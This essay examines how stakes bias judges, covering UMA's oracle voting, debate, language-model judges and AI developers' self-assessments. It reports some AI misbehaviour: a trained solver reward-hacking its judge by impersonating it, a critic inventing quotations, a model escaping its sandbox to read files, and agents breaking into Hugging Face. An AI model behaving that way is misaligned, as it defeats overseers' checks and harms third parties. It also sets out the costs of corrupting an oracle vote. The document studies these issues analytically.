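On the betting site Polymarket, people trade shares in the possible outcomes of an event. A share in the winning outcome pays $1 and the others pay nothing, so someone has to decide which outcome won. A data feed settles bets on short-term price movements. For other questions the site uses UMA, an optimistic oracle, which accepts a proposed answer unless someone posts money to dispute it. UMA holds a vote only when people disagree. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of such markets, contrasts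 UMA with two designs from 2014. Truthcoin put outcomes to a vote, and a design from Princeton left them to trusted arbiters.

Suppose traders in a market bet on whether a parliament will pass a bill by 30 June. On 1 July anyone can propose the answer "yes" by posting a bond, typically $750. For the next two hours anyone else can challenge it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles on "yes" and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward. Someone who proposes a wrong answer, or any answer too early, loses the bond.

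A first challenge starts a new round, in which someone can again propose an answer, so people can correct a simple mistake quickly without a vote. Only a second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's own tokens. They get 24 to 48 hours to debate the evidence on the chat platform Discord and then about 48 hours to vote. Polymarket can clarify a market's rules during this process, but it cannot change the basic intent of the question. Under rules Polymarket published earlier, a proposer who won the vote recovered the bond plus half of the challenger's, so a baseless challenge was expensive too.

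To vote, holders must deposit their tokens with UMA (staking). Each voter submits a concealed vote in the first 24 hours and reveals it in the next 24, and votes are weighted by deposit size. According to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's documentation of the voting system, an answer wins only if the holders of 65% of all deposited tokens agree on it and at least 5 million tokens are used to vote. Otherwise the question rolls over to another round. When the current system started in 2023, users could delete a question after four rollovers.

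UMA then slashes the losers, taking part of their deposits. At launch it took 0.1% for each wrong or missed vote and shared the money among those who had voted for the winning answer. A holder with $100,000 in tokens would lose $100. Depositors also earn new tokens at a steady rate, and UMA chose the penalty so that someone who never voted, or always voted wrongly, would earn roughly nothing overall.

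### How much money must be at risk

The bonds alone cannot deter a large fraud. Once an outcome is clear, shares in the losing side may cost only a cent or two, and someone who bought millions of them could afford to lose many $750 bonds. But anyone can challenge a false proposal for the same $750, so the fraud succeeds only if its organisers can also win the vote. They can force a vote by challenging the true answer twice. The system's security therefore depends on how much it costs to win a vote dishonestly.

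Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how much money voters must deposit to make such a fraud unprofitable:

required deposit = possible gain from a false result ÷ share of votes needed to control it

Suppose a false result would bring a group of voters $6.5 million and they need 65% of the votes. Voters' deposits must then total $6.5 million ÷ 0.65 = $10 million. At that total, the group must own $6.5 million of the deposits to win, and losing all of it afterwards would cancel the gain. If deposits total only $8 million, the group needs $5.2 million and still gains $1.3 million after losing it.

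A higher voting threshold would reduce the required deposit but make obstruction easier. At 65%, holders of slightly more than 35% of the tokens can already prevent any answer from winning.

To see whether real deposits were large enough, Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 Polymarket markets challenged before June 2026. They estimated the possible gain in each from the total value of the bets still open. In 24 markets, the required deposit was larger than everything UMA's voters had deposited. Deposits were large enough for the other markets, but only if a dishonest voter would lose the whole deposit. At the 0.1% penalty rate UMA launched with, a group that had deposited $6.5 million would lose $6,500. For a 0.1% penalty to offset a gain of $6.5 million, voters would have to deposit $10 billion.

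The condition also fails if the same deposit protects several markets at once. Suppose a second market offers another $6.5 million for a false result, and the same $10 million backs both. A group that owns $6.5 million of the deposit can then corrupt both votes, gaining $13 million and losing its $6.5 million only once, even though each market looks safe on its own. The two markets together need a deposit of $20 million.

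Liu and colleagues therefore let voters commit the same money to more than one market, within a limit. They divide each market's required deposit among its voters, in proportion to what each has committed there, and a voter's shares across all markets may not add up to more than that voter owns. Suppose someone with $1 million is the only backer of two markets that need $600,000 each. The shares total $1.2 million, so one market must wait. If this voter has committed $600,000 to each market and a second voter puts $1 million behind one of them, the first voter's share of that market drops to $225,000. The first voter's total is then $825,000, and both markets can go ahead.

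Enough voters must also check the evidence. UMA's penalty for missing a vote depends on the size of the voter's deposit, but the work of checking doesn't. At the launch rate, a voter with $1,000 deposited loses $1 by not voting. If checking takes 20 minutes, which Liu and colleagues value at $4, not voting is cheaper. They propose a separate reward for each disputed market. In their simulations, a reward of $120 or less was enough for 99% of the markets that passed the deposit test, assuming that checking took about five minutes. Such a small reward could work because one or two large depositors were often enough.

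### When the majority decides what is true

The deposit deters fraud only if dishonest voters lose it. Liu and colleagues point out that in UMA and other systems where the vote is final, the winning answer is correct by definition. Slashing deposits therefore punishes voters for disagreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

In the $10 million example, a group with 65% of the deposits votes for the false answer and wins, so it loses nothing. The honest voters, who hold the other $3.5 million, have voted "wrongly", so UMA takes $3,500 from them at the launch rate and gives it to the group. The group would lose money only if its fraud failed, and even then the loss would be small.

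Defenders of these systems expect a corrupt majority to lose money, because it holds many of the oracle's tokens, which should lose value if people stop trusting the oracle. But that loss doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the fraud. If the price fell by 20%, a group with $6.5 million in tokens would lose $1.3 million, a fifth of what it had gained. Honest token holders would also lose 20%, and the cheated bettors would get nothing.

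This way of scoring votes also affects voters who have no bet on the question. Suppose a voter with $100,000 deposited believes the true answer is "no" but thinks "yes" has a 70% chance of winning. The expected penalty is $70 for voting "no" and $30 for voting "yes", so a voter who cares only about money will vote "yes". If enough voters reason this way, "yes" wins because they expected it to, even if they all think it is false.

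UMA's answer relies on the idea of a *Schelling point*, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The truth is an obvious candidate because all the voters can look at the same evidence. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives this as the reason for concealing votes until everyone has cast them. The argument works best when the question is clear and no voter holds far more tokens than the rest. But it applies only to voters who do not collude, and concealing votes cannot stop people from agreeing on an answer beforehand. Even without an agreement, an open debate on Discord may show how a large holder intends to vote. If that holder has 30% of the tokens, the other voters have a strong reason to expect that answer over another. UMA's voting records can help show what happened in its real disputes.

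### Paying judges who hold bets

Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, tried to design a vote in which people with bets on the outcome would still report honestly. They made two main changes to a simple majority vote.

First, they weakened each voter's influence on the payout. If seven of ten arbiters report "yes", each "yes" share pays 70 cents, so no arbiter can flip the whole market alone. An arbiter who holds 1,000 "yes" shares can still gain $100 by falsely reporting "yes", because that one report raises the value of each share by 10 cents.

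Second, Freeman and colleagues changed what arbiters earn for agreeing. The system pairs each arbiter with another at random and pays both if their reports match, but it pays more for a match on the less expected answer. In the basic version, if the market closed at 90% "yes", two arbiters who both reported "no" would earn nine times as much as two who both reported "yes". An arbiter who finds surprising evidence therefore has a reason to report it. They then adjusted the amounts so that honest reports pay equally well whichever answer the evidence supports.

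The payments must be large enough to outweigh the arbiter's bet. Let n be the number of shares an arbiter holds, m the number of arbiters and k the scale of the payments, which is the most that one arbiter can receive. Let δ measure how clear the question is. It is the chance that another arbiter saw "yes" if you saw "yes", minus the chance that they saw "yes" if you saw "no". For the winner of a basketball championship δ is close to 1, and for whether a candidate lied in a televised debate it is much lower. If the others report truthfully, honesty is the best choice when

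k ≥ 2n / (m × δ).

With 1,000 shares, ten arbiters and δ = 0.8, k must be at least $250. Honest reporting then earns an average of kδ/2 = $100 more than lying, which matches the gain from the false report. For a vague question, where δ is 0.3, the minimum k rises to about $667. Adding arbiters doesn't reduce the total cost, because with 100 instead of ten, each false report is worth a tenth as much but there are ten times as many people to pay.

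Fees on trades would fund the payments. Freeman and colleagues calculated that a fee between 4% and 5% would be enough for a very clear question if no arbiter accounted for more than 0.1% of the money in the market. They assumed a worst case, in which arbiters could trade repeatedly and buy at the lowest possible price.

The result shows that a resolver can hold a bet and still have good reason to be honest. But the result depends on a limit to each arbiter's bets, which nobody can check in an anonymous market. Freeman and colleagues would assign arbiters only after trading closes, so that a cheat could not know which market to buy into. Even so, honesty is only one stable outcome. If all the arbiters report "yes" whatever they have seen, their reports always match, and they may earn more than by telling the truth.

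### A reviewer above the voters

Liu and colleagues instead add a second level of judgement. A vote still settles the market at once, but the deposits behind the winning answer stay locked for a set period (48 hours in their simulations). During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the protocol takes the deposits that supported it and uses them to compensate the people who lost money.

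The review doesn't reverse the result. Holders of the false answer have already collected their winnings, so the protocol relies on the threat of losing the deposit to deter fraud. The required $10 million deposit is therefore enough only if dishonest voters are certain to lose it. Liu and colleagues assume that someone appeals every manipulated result and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. If the reviewer caught only half the false results, the required deposit would double to $20 million.

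The protocol thus still needs a reviewer whom everyone can trust to decide appeals. Most markets never reach an appeal, and a reviewer who handles a few cases a year can give each one more care. But a reviewer with its own bets could spare dishonest voters or slash honest ones, and it has no deposit in the protocol to lose if it does.

The reviewer must also be able to tell which answer was right. Liu and colleagues leave out ambiguous markets, such as one about whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's outfit counted as a suit, because it is unfair to slash people's stakes over a question without a single correct answer. Safety thresholds can be ambiguous too, as with Anthropic's borderline estimate of how much AI had sped up its research.

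### Insurers with their own money at risk

An insurer's capital might be the closest thing to a deposit in AI. The AI Frontiers essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, republished in 2026 by the legal research institute LawAI, argues for compulsory liability insurance. Several American bills would have developers choose and pay a licensed verifier. That verifier would lose little if it passed a dangerous model, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the harm.

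Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion and puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 1%. It expects to pay an average of $10 million a year and sets its price accordingly. If the true chance is 3%, it will pay an average of $30 million a year and lose $20 million. If it overestimates the risk, a competitor can take the customer by charging less. The insurer therefore has a stake in getting the verdict right, since it loses from errors in either direction. A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, as it could for a lenient auditor, but a lenient insurer would have to pay the claims it had underestimated.

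The essay uses car insurance as its model. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want those ratings to be right because they pay the claims. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurance company, adds that an insurer can have more reason to prevent harm than its customers do. A homeowner who fireproofs a house gains nothing from also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on every house.

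The comparison with cars is generous, because crashes are common and insurers can learn from them quickly. Insurance against cyberattacks is probably a better guide to AI. As another LawAI post recounts, insurers had little idea how often attacks happened or what they cost, since most companies did not have to report them and kept quiet. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and says it never developed ways to verify customers' security. CSIS sees the same gap in AI, where insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Such an insurer can charge more for the uncertainty, but it can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

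Insurers' losses are limited too. An insurer whose liability is capped at $1 billion has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that costs $1 billion from one that costs $100 billion. Removing the cap wouldn't help much, because a large enough disaster would bankrupt the insurer. And like a lax regulator, an insurer that underestimated the risk of a rare disaster could have a clean record for years.

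### Stakes for the advocates, none for the judge

Courts deal with interested parties by letting them argue and giving the decision to someone else. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge, who gains nothing either way, decides which of them wins. This relies on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a lie gives the opponent an easy way to win, and the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge can then know less than the debaters, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

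In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether opposed stakes improve training. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker model that judged its solutions and was not itself trained or rewarded. In one version, the solver had no opponent. In the other, a critic argued that the solution was wrong, and the two split the reward. If the judge sided with the solver in six of eight votes, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

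Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, the solver did this almost every time, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy was small, but the solver kept it as training went on, which is valuable when nobody has the correct answers needed to tell when to stop training.

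Opposed stakes can protect a judge from one interested party while exposing it to another. The critic gained from a verdict of "wrong", so late in training it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when its instructions told it to. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of its criticisms, and they think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a chance to reply made the verdicts more reliable.

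Human judges also seem to benefit from debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and roughly half started with a false belief about the subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Reading a single advocate, whom the researchers assigned to the true or the false side, did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference chance could easily explain. Hearing the other side therefore seems to matter more than hearing an expert, though people who had read a debate still got more than two in five answers wrong.

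In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of one model judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed solution. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts and cut its false passes (approvals of wrong answers) by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the criticism without testing it.

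Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and both puzzles and mathematics have answers that a computer can check. But the finding suggests that a developer could hold a debate about its own model and still get the verdict it wanted just by supplying a weak critic. Even an impartial judge would learn almost nothing from the critic's side.

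## The case for using models as judges

Another way to deal with a judge's stake is to use a language model, which holds no shares or tokens and has no contract to renew. It is also cheap enough to grade far more work than people could.

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argued for using models to judge the outcomes of betting markets. (The publisher belongs to a venture capital firm, and Hall advises technology companies and blockchain protocols.) One of his examples is a market on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and more than $6 million in trades depended on which account the market accepted.

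Hall wants whoever creates a market to choose its judge before anyone bets. The creator would record on the blockchain the exact version of the model, its prompt and the sources it may consult. Traders who disliked these choices could stay away. After the event, the same model would run the same prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have nobody to bribe, and would have to plant false reports in the sources or corrupt the model's training data long in advance. Hall expects the model to make mistakes, but thinks traders can allow for them if they know which model will judge.

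Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* objects that language models are not designed to give the same answer twice. They usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a "yes" on one run and a "no" on the next. Repeating the prompt shows how often this happens, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models, found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, meaning they favoured an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt.

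A tester can expose this bias by swapping the answers and running the judge again. That is hard to do with a person, who may remember the first time. People also couldn't match the volume. At a minute per judgment, one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 541,000 of them.

### Where models already judge

Developers mostly use model judges when there is no answer key. A program can mark a multiple-choice test, but someone has to read an essay or a piece of advice, and human graders are expensive and hard to scale, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) notes. Model judges therefore score many of the tests that developers use to compare models. Model judges also supply rewards in training and help select machine-written training text, according to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field. A lenient judge does more damage in training than in a test, because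 the model learns whatever the judge rewards.

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes an automatic grader used in safety testing to check whether a model's replies are "not_unsafe". Anthropic uses two models for its main test of behaviour. One plays the user and simulates the results of the tested model's actions, and the other scores what the tested model does. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the method, the scoring model rated 2,300 sessions with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, such an audit supports a headline finding that Mythos 5.1 behaves slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5.

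Model judges also review the work of agents. An agent may work for hours, and its final report may not show everything it did. Some newer judges are therefore agents too. They can carry out checks, such as running the code they are reviewing, and use the results in their verdicts.

### One grading call

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models settle questions from Kalshi, an American betting exchange whose own staff decide the results. One question was whether the word "Star" would appear in the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album.

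The prompt gave the model the role of an expert at resolving such markets. It instructed the model to read all the evidence, prioritize reports of things that had already happened, and use its best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous. It then gave the question, up to ten web sources, and Kalshi's criteria, which served as the rubric and included rules for matching words in lyrics. The model had to answer "yes" or "no", with its reasons and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

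One model answered "no" with a confidence of 0.75. Its written reasons show that it mistook "Star" for a performer's name. The other two also answered "no", reporting that the lyric sources did not mention the word. Kalshi had settled the market as "yes". A person might have made the same mistakes, but might not have left such a clear record of them.

A call in a safety test has the same parts. The developer supplies a risky request, the tested model's reply and a rubric that defines an unsafe reply, and the judge returns a label. If the judge labels 985 of 1,000 replies "not unsafe", the tested model scores 98.5%. The developer still writes the rubric, decides what score is good enough and picks the judge. The choice of judge matters because in *Reliability without Validity* some judges moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark to another.

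### Disputed bets as a test

Betting disputes offer a way to compare model judges with human ones. In April 2026, Wen, Zhou and Huang took 259 disputed Polymarket markets that UMA had settled (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). They instructed five models to apply Polymarket's rules and to search the web only for information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

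| Model | Agreement with UMA's result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

All five models are far behind the current ones, which might agree with UMA more often. But agreement with UMA doesn't measure accuracy. Suppose that UMA is right in 90% of markets and a model agrees with it in 90%. The model could be right every time, if it disagrees only where UMA is wrong, or just 80% of the time, if it repeats all of UMA's errors and adds its own. The study cannot distinguish these cases. If a large token holder had swung a vote towards a false answer, the study would have counted a model's true answer as an error.

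The models may also have found the crowd's view instead of working out the answer. Wen and colleagues enforced the date limit only through the prompt, so a search could still have turned up the final ruling. Even pages from before the date limit might include market prices or arguments from people with bets. UMA built a bot that answers market questions for about half a cent each and checks its answers against Polymarket's live prices. The verdict of such a judge may reflect the views of people with bets, even though the judge has none itself.

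Some of the 259 markets probably never reached a vote. Wen and colleagues describe a typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a settlement. On Polymarket, a first dispute only reopens the question, so a market that followed this sequence settled without a vote because nobody challenged the second proposal. Such markets were probably easier to judge than those that went to a vote. Wen and colleagues recommend using models to complement human voters, not to replace them.

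A May 2026 study by Kota controlled the evidence more tightly. It used 1,189 questions from markets that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the results in training. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta all received the same sources, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched Kalshi's ruling on 82.4% of questions. A confidence-weighted vote among the three matched it on 83.4%.

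If the three models had made independent mistakes, a simple majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But they tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time. In one case, the sources implied that bills in Congress would cut about $825 billion from Medicaid, and the question was whether the first such bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion. Kalshi had ruled "yes", but all three models answered "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

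Agreement among the models helped separate easy questions from hard ones. When they were unanimous and their average confidence was high, which happened on 47% of the questions, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time. When they split, the majority matched Kalshi only 58% of the time. Kota suggests letting models settle the first group and sending the rest to people. The 97.9% may be slightly too high, because Kota set the confidence cut-off using the same questions. The larger problem is that human judges would still decide the hard cases, where a stake in the result matters most.

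Kota also tried a version in which the models read one another's reasons and could change their answers. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken arguments. But 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which is too even a split to explain the fall. Most of the gap existed before the discussion began. When models agreed from the start, they were right 80% of the time in this version, compared with 88% in the version without discussion. The opening prompts differed slightly, and the one used before the discussion told the models to decide "based only on the evidence provided". If that wording caused the difference, whoever writes a judge's prompt can considerably influence its verdicts.

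This study is also limited by its use of Kalshi's rulings as the ground truth, because those rulings can be wrong. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* quotes an email in which Kalshi told traders that it had settled an American football market "in error".

### Tests that a program can check

Model judges do best on questions with a clear official answer. Kota's models matched Kalshi on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* tested a single model on 1,660 Polymarket outcomes. Kota reports that this model was right on 99.7% of sports questions and about 84% of political ones. A market does not need a judge for the clearest questions, such as the price bets that Polymarket settles from a data feed.

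AI developers can remove judgment from some of their tests in the same way. A *unit test* runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. To test a function that sorts numbers, it might supply 3, 1, 2 and require 1, 2, 3. A *formal proof* can cover every possible input. Someone states in a logical language what the code must do, and a proof checker confirms each step of the proof that the code does it. Nobody's opinion of the code affects either result, and anyone with the files can repeat the check.

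A program can score some tests of dangerous abilities. In ExploitBench, a program can check whether an attack gained control of its target. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and Astra scored 100%, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A program can also record whether an agent deleted its logs or opened a forbidden file.

It is much harder for a program to determine how serious such an act was. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it was running in, to read files outside it. A log can show that this happened, but Anthropic had to judge how much it mattered, and rated the incident low severity.

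Even a numerical score may need interpretation. In a test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had apparently reached the top of the test's useful range and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but weighing them required judgment rather than a fixed pass mark, and Anthropic had an interest in accepting them.

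Fixed checks cannot answer many safety questions, such as whether laboratory instructions would help a novice, whether a reply would mislead its reader, or whether a set of safeguards reduces a risk enough. A failed attack also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability.

Someone must also write the test, and the test may not measure what they intended. If a unit test uses the same ten lists every time, a program that has memorised ten answers will pass. A proof that nobody can open a file without the password doesn't cover a thief who has the password. Hall's a16z crypto article describes a betting contract with a similar flaw, which settled the end date of a US government shutdown by what a federal agency's website showed. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website did not change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly bet on the 12th lost.

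Kalshi tests the wording of its contracts with an agent built on Claude, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. That may catch some flaws, but disputes are hard to predict from the wording alone. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model correctly identified whether a market had led to a dispute 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kalshi also still writes the rules itself, like a developer that writes the tests for its own model.

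### Whether the judge is disinterested

When no program can check the answer to a question, the judge must be a person or a model. Hall prefers a model partly because it "has no financial stake in the outcome". That argument is strong when the model is judging who won a foreign election. But in an AI evaluation, the judge may be made by the company whose product it is grading. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a review by Claude of the company's alignment assessment. Such a judge earns no money from a pass, but it could still favour one if it overrates work like its own or if its training rewarded leniency. The case for model judges therefore depends on a broader claim than Hall's, that the judge has no interest in the verdict, financial or otherwise.

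## Do developers' own grades lean in their favour?

Letting developers grade themselves makes sense only if their grades stay accurate when they have a lot to gain from a pass. Nobody has measured this across the industry. But several disputes from 2025 and 2026 show what companies did when their own rules could have held up a release, and drug research has much better data on a similar question.

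### The missing safeguard in GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's critics read its Preparedness Framework as requiring two kinds of safeguard for that rating. One kind stops customers from misusing the model. The other protects against the model deceiving staff, hiding its abilities or sabotaging research when the company uses it in-house. OpenAI had only the first kind in place.

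In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI argued that a model needs the second kind only if it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's "ambiguous" wording could suggest otherwise, and promised to clarify it in future versions. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It had no robust test for it, so it relied on substitutes such as the TerminalBench benchmark and on the opinion of its own experts.

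The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law that since January 2026 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for long unaided tasks. It also said OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. California's attorney general would not say whether the state was investigating.

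The system card contains better evidence of a lean than the dispute over wording does. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed that it did. It also had no reliable way to rule out long-range autonomy, but it assumed that the model fell short. Assuming High cyber capability called for safeguards that OpenAI had already built, while assuming long-range autonomy would have called for safeguards that, by its own account, were not yet adequate.

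The card also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. The center's experts were directing the work, so this doesn't prove that the model could run a long project alone. But it is relevant evidence, and OpenAI doesn't mention it when discussing autonomy. The gap in testing wasn't new, either. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* records that OpenAI had already listed long-range autonomy as a "research category" in its revised framework.

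The argument resumed in July, when agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Calvin and two other critics said the models seemed to have reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of them, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston, acknowledged a possible loophole, because part of the definition requires a model to find flaws "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified.

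OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spent part of that month in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

In September OpenAI described Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, as the first model it was rating Critical. It had therefore not given that rating to the models that did break in. That may be the right reading of the rule, because one break-in doesn't show that a model can defeat "many hardened" systems. But when the question of whether those models were Critical was most pressing, OpenAI gave no answer that outsiders could check.

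By then, OpenAI monitored all work in which Astra models used tools, and alerted staff who could stop the work. The company also accepted that the framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra, because the model combined cyber capability with autonomy. So it had adopted much of what the Midas Project had wanted in February, but only after an incident.

### When tests stop ruling a danger out

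In the same month, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a threshold at which its rules called for stronger protections. The model scored so highly on most of the relevant tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it fell short. The company therefore based its verdict mainly on a survey of 16 employees and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

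METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the report's February edition, describes how the survey worked. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, even though a 45% chance is not reassuring.

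The survey's wording also hinted at the expected result. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input into the decision on the threshold, and the table with the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

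Following up only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose one person in five would change their mind if asked again, whatever they first answered. Asking only the five who thought the model might qualify would reduce their number to four on average. Asking all 16 would raise it to about six, because about two of the other 11 would also change their minds. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

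METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on nobody having credibly reported, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. So Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but its survey could easily have produced the same verdict if the model had been dangerous. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It responded "Yikes" to the use of a staff survey but accepted the safety level at which Anthropic released the model. Mowshowitz thought every other company's system was worse.

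Later system cards still depend heavily on judgement. Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview. In June it decided that Mythos 5 had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". By July its threshold for AI research concerned dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic assessed this partly from the trend in its models' capabilities and from internal measures. It bases some of its estimates of AI's role in its research on ratings by its own models.

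Outside evidence now plays a larger part in these verdicts. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its own assessment. After the summer's security incidents, it also raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". The card for Mythos 5.2 in November includes a METR report on the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) was still not satisfied, and discussed Anthropic's autonomy verdict in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

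When tests are inconclusive, the verdict depends on the company's default. OpenAI's rule for cyber capability was to assume the worst if it couldn't rule a danger out, and in August it did the same with Astra, even though this significantly set back its research. Anthropic's survey had the opposite default, since the model passed unless enough staff thought it more likely than not that it met the capability threshold. A developer can therefore make its verdicts much more lenient or strict by changing the default, without changing a threshold or a test score.

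### Changing the rule

Later in February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier promise to pause development if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes this account alongside chief scientist Jared Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

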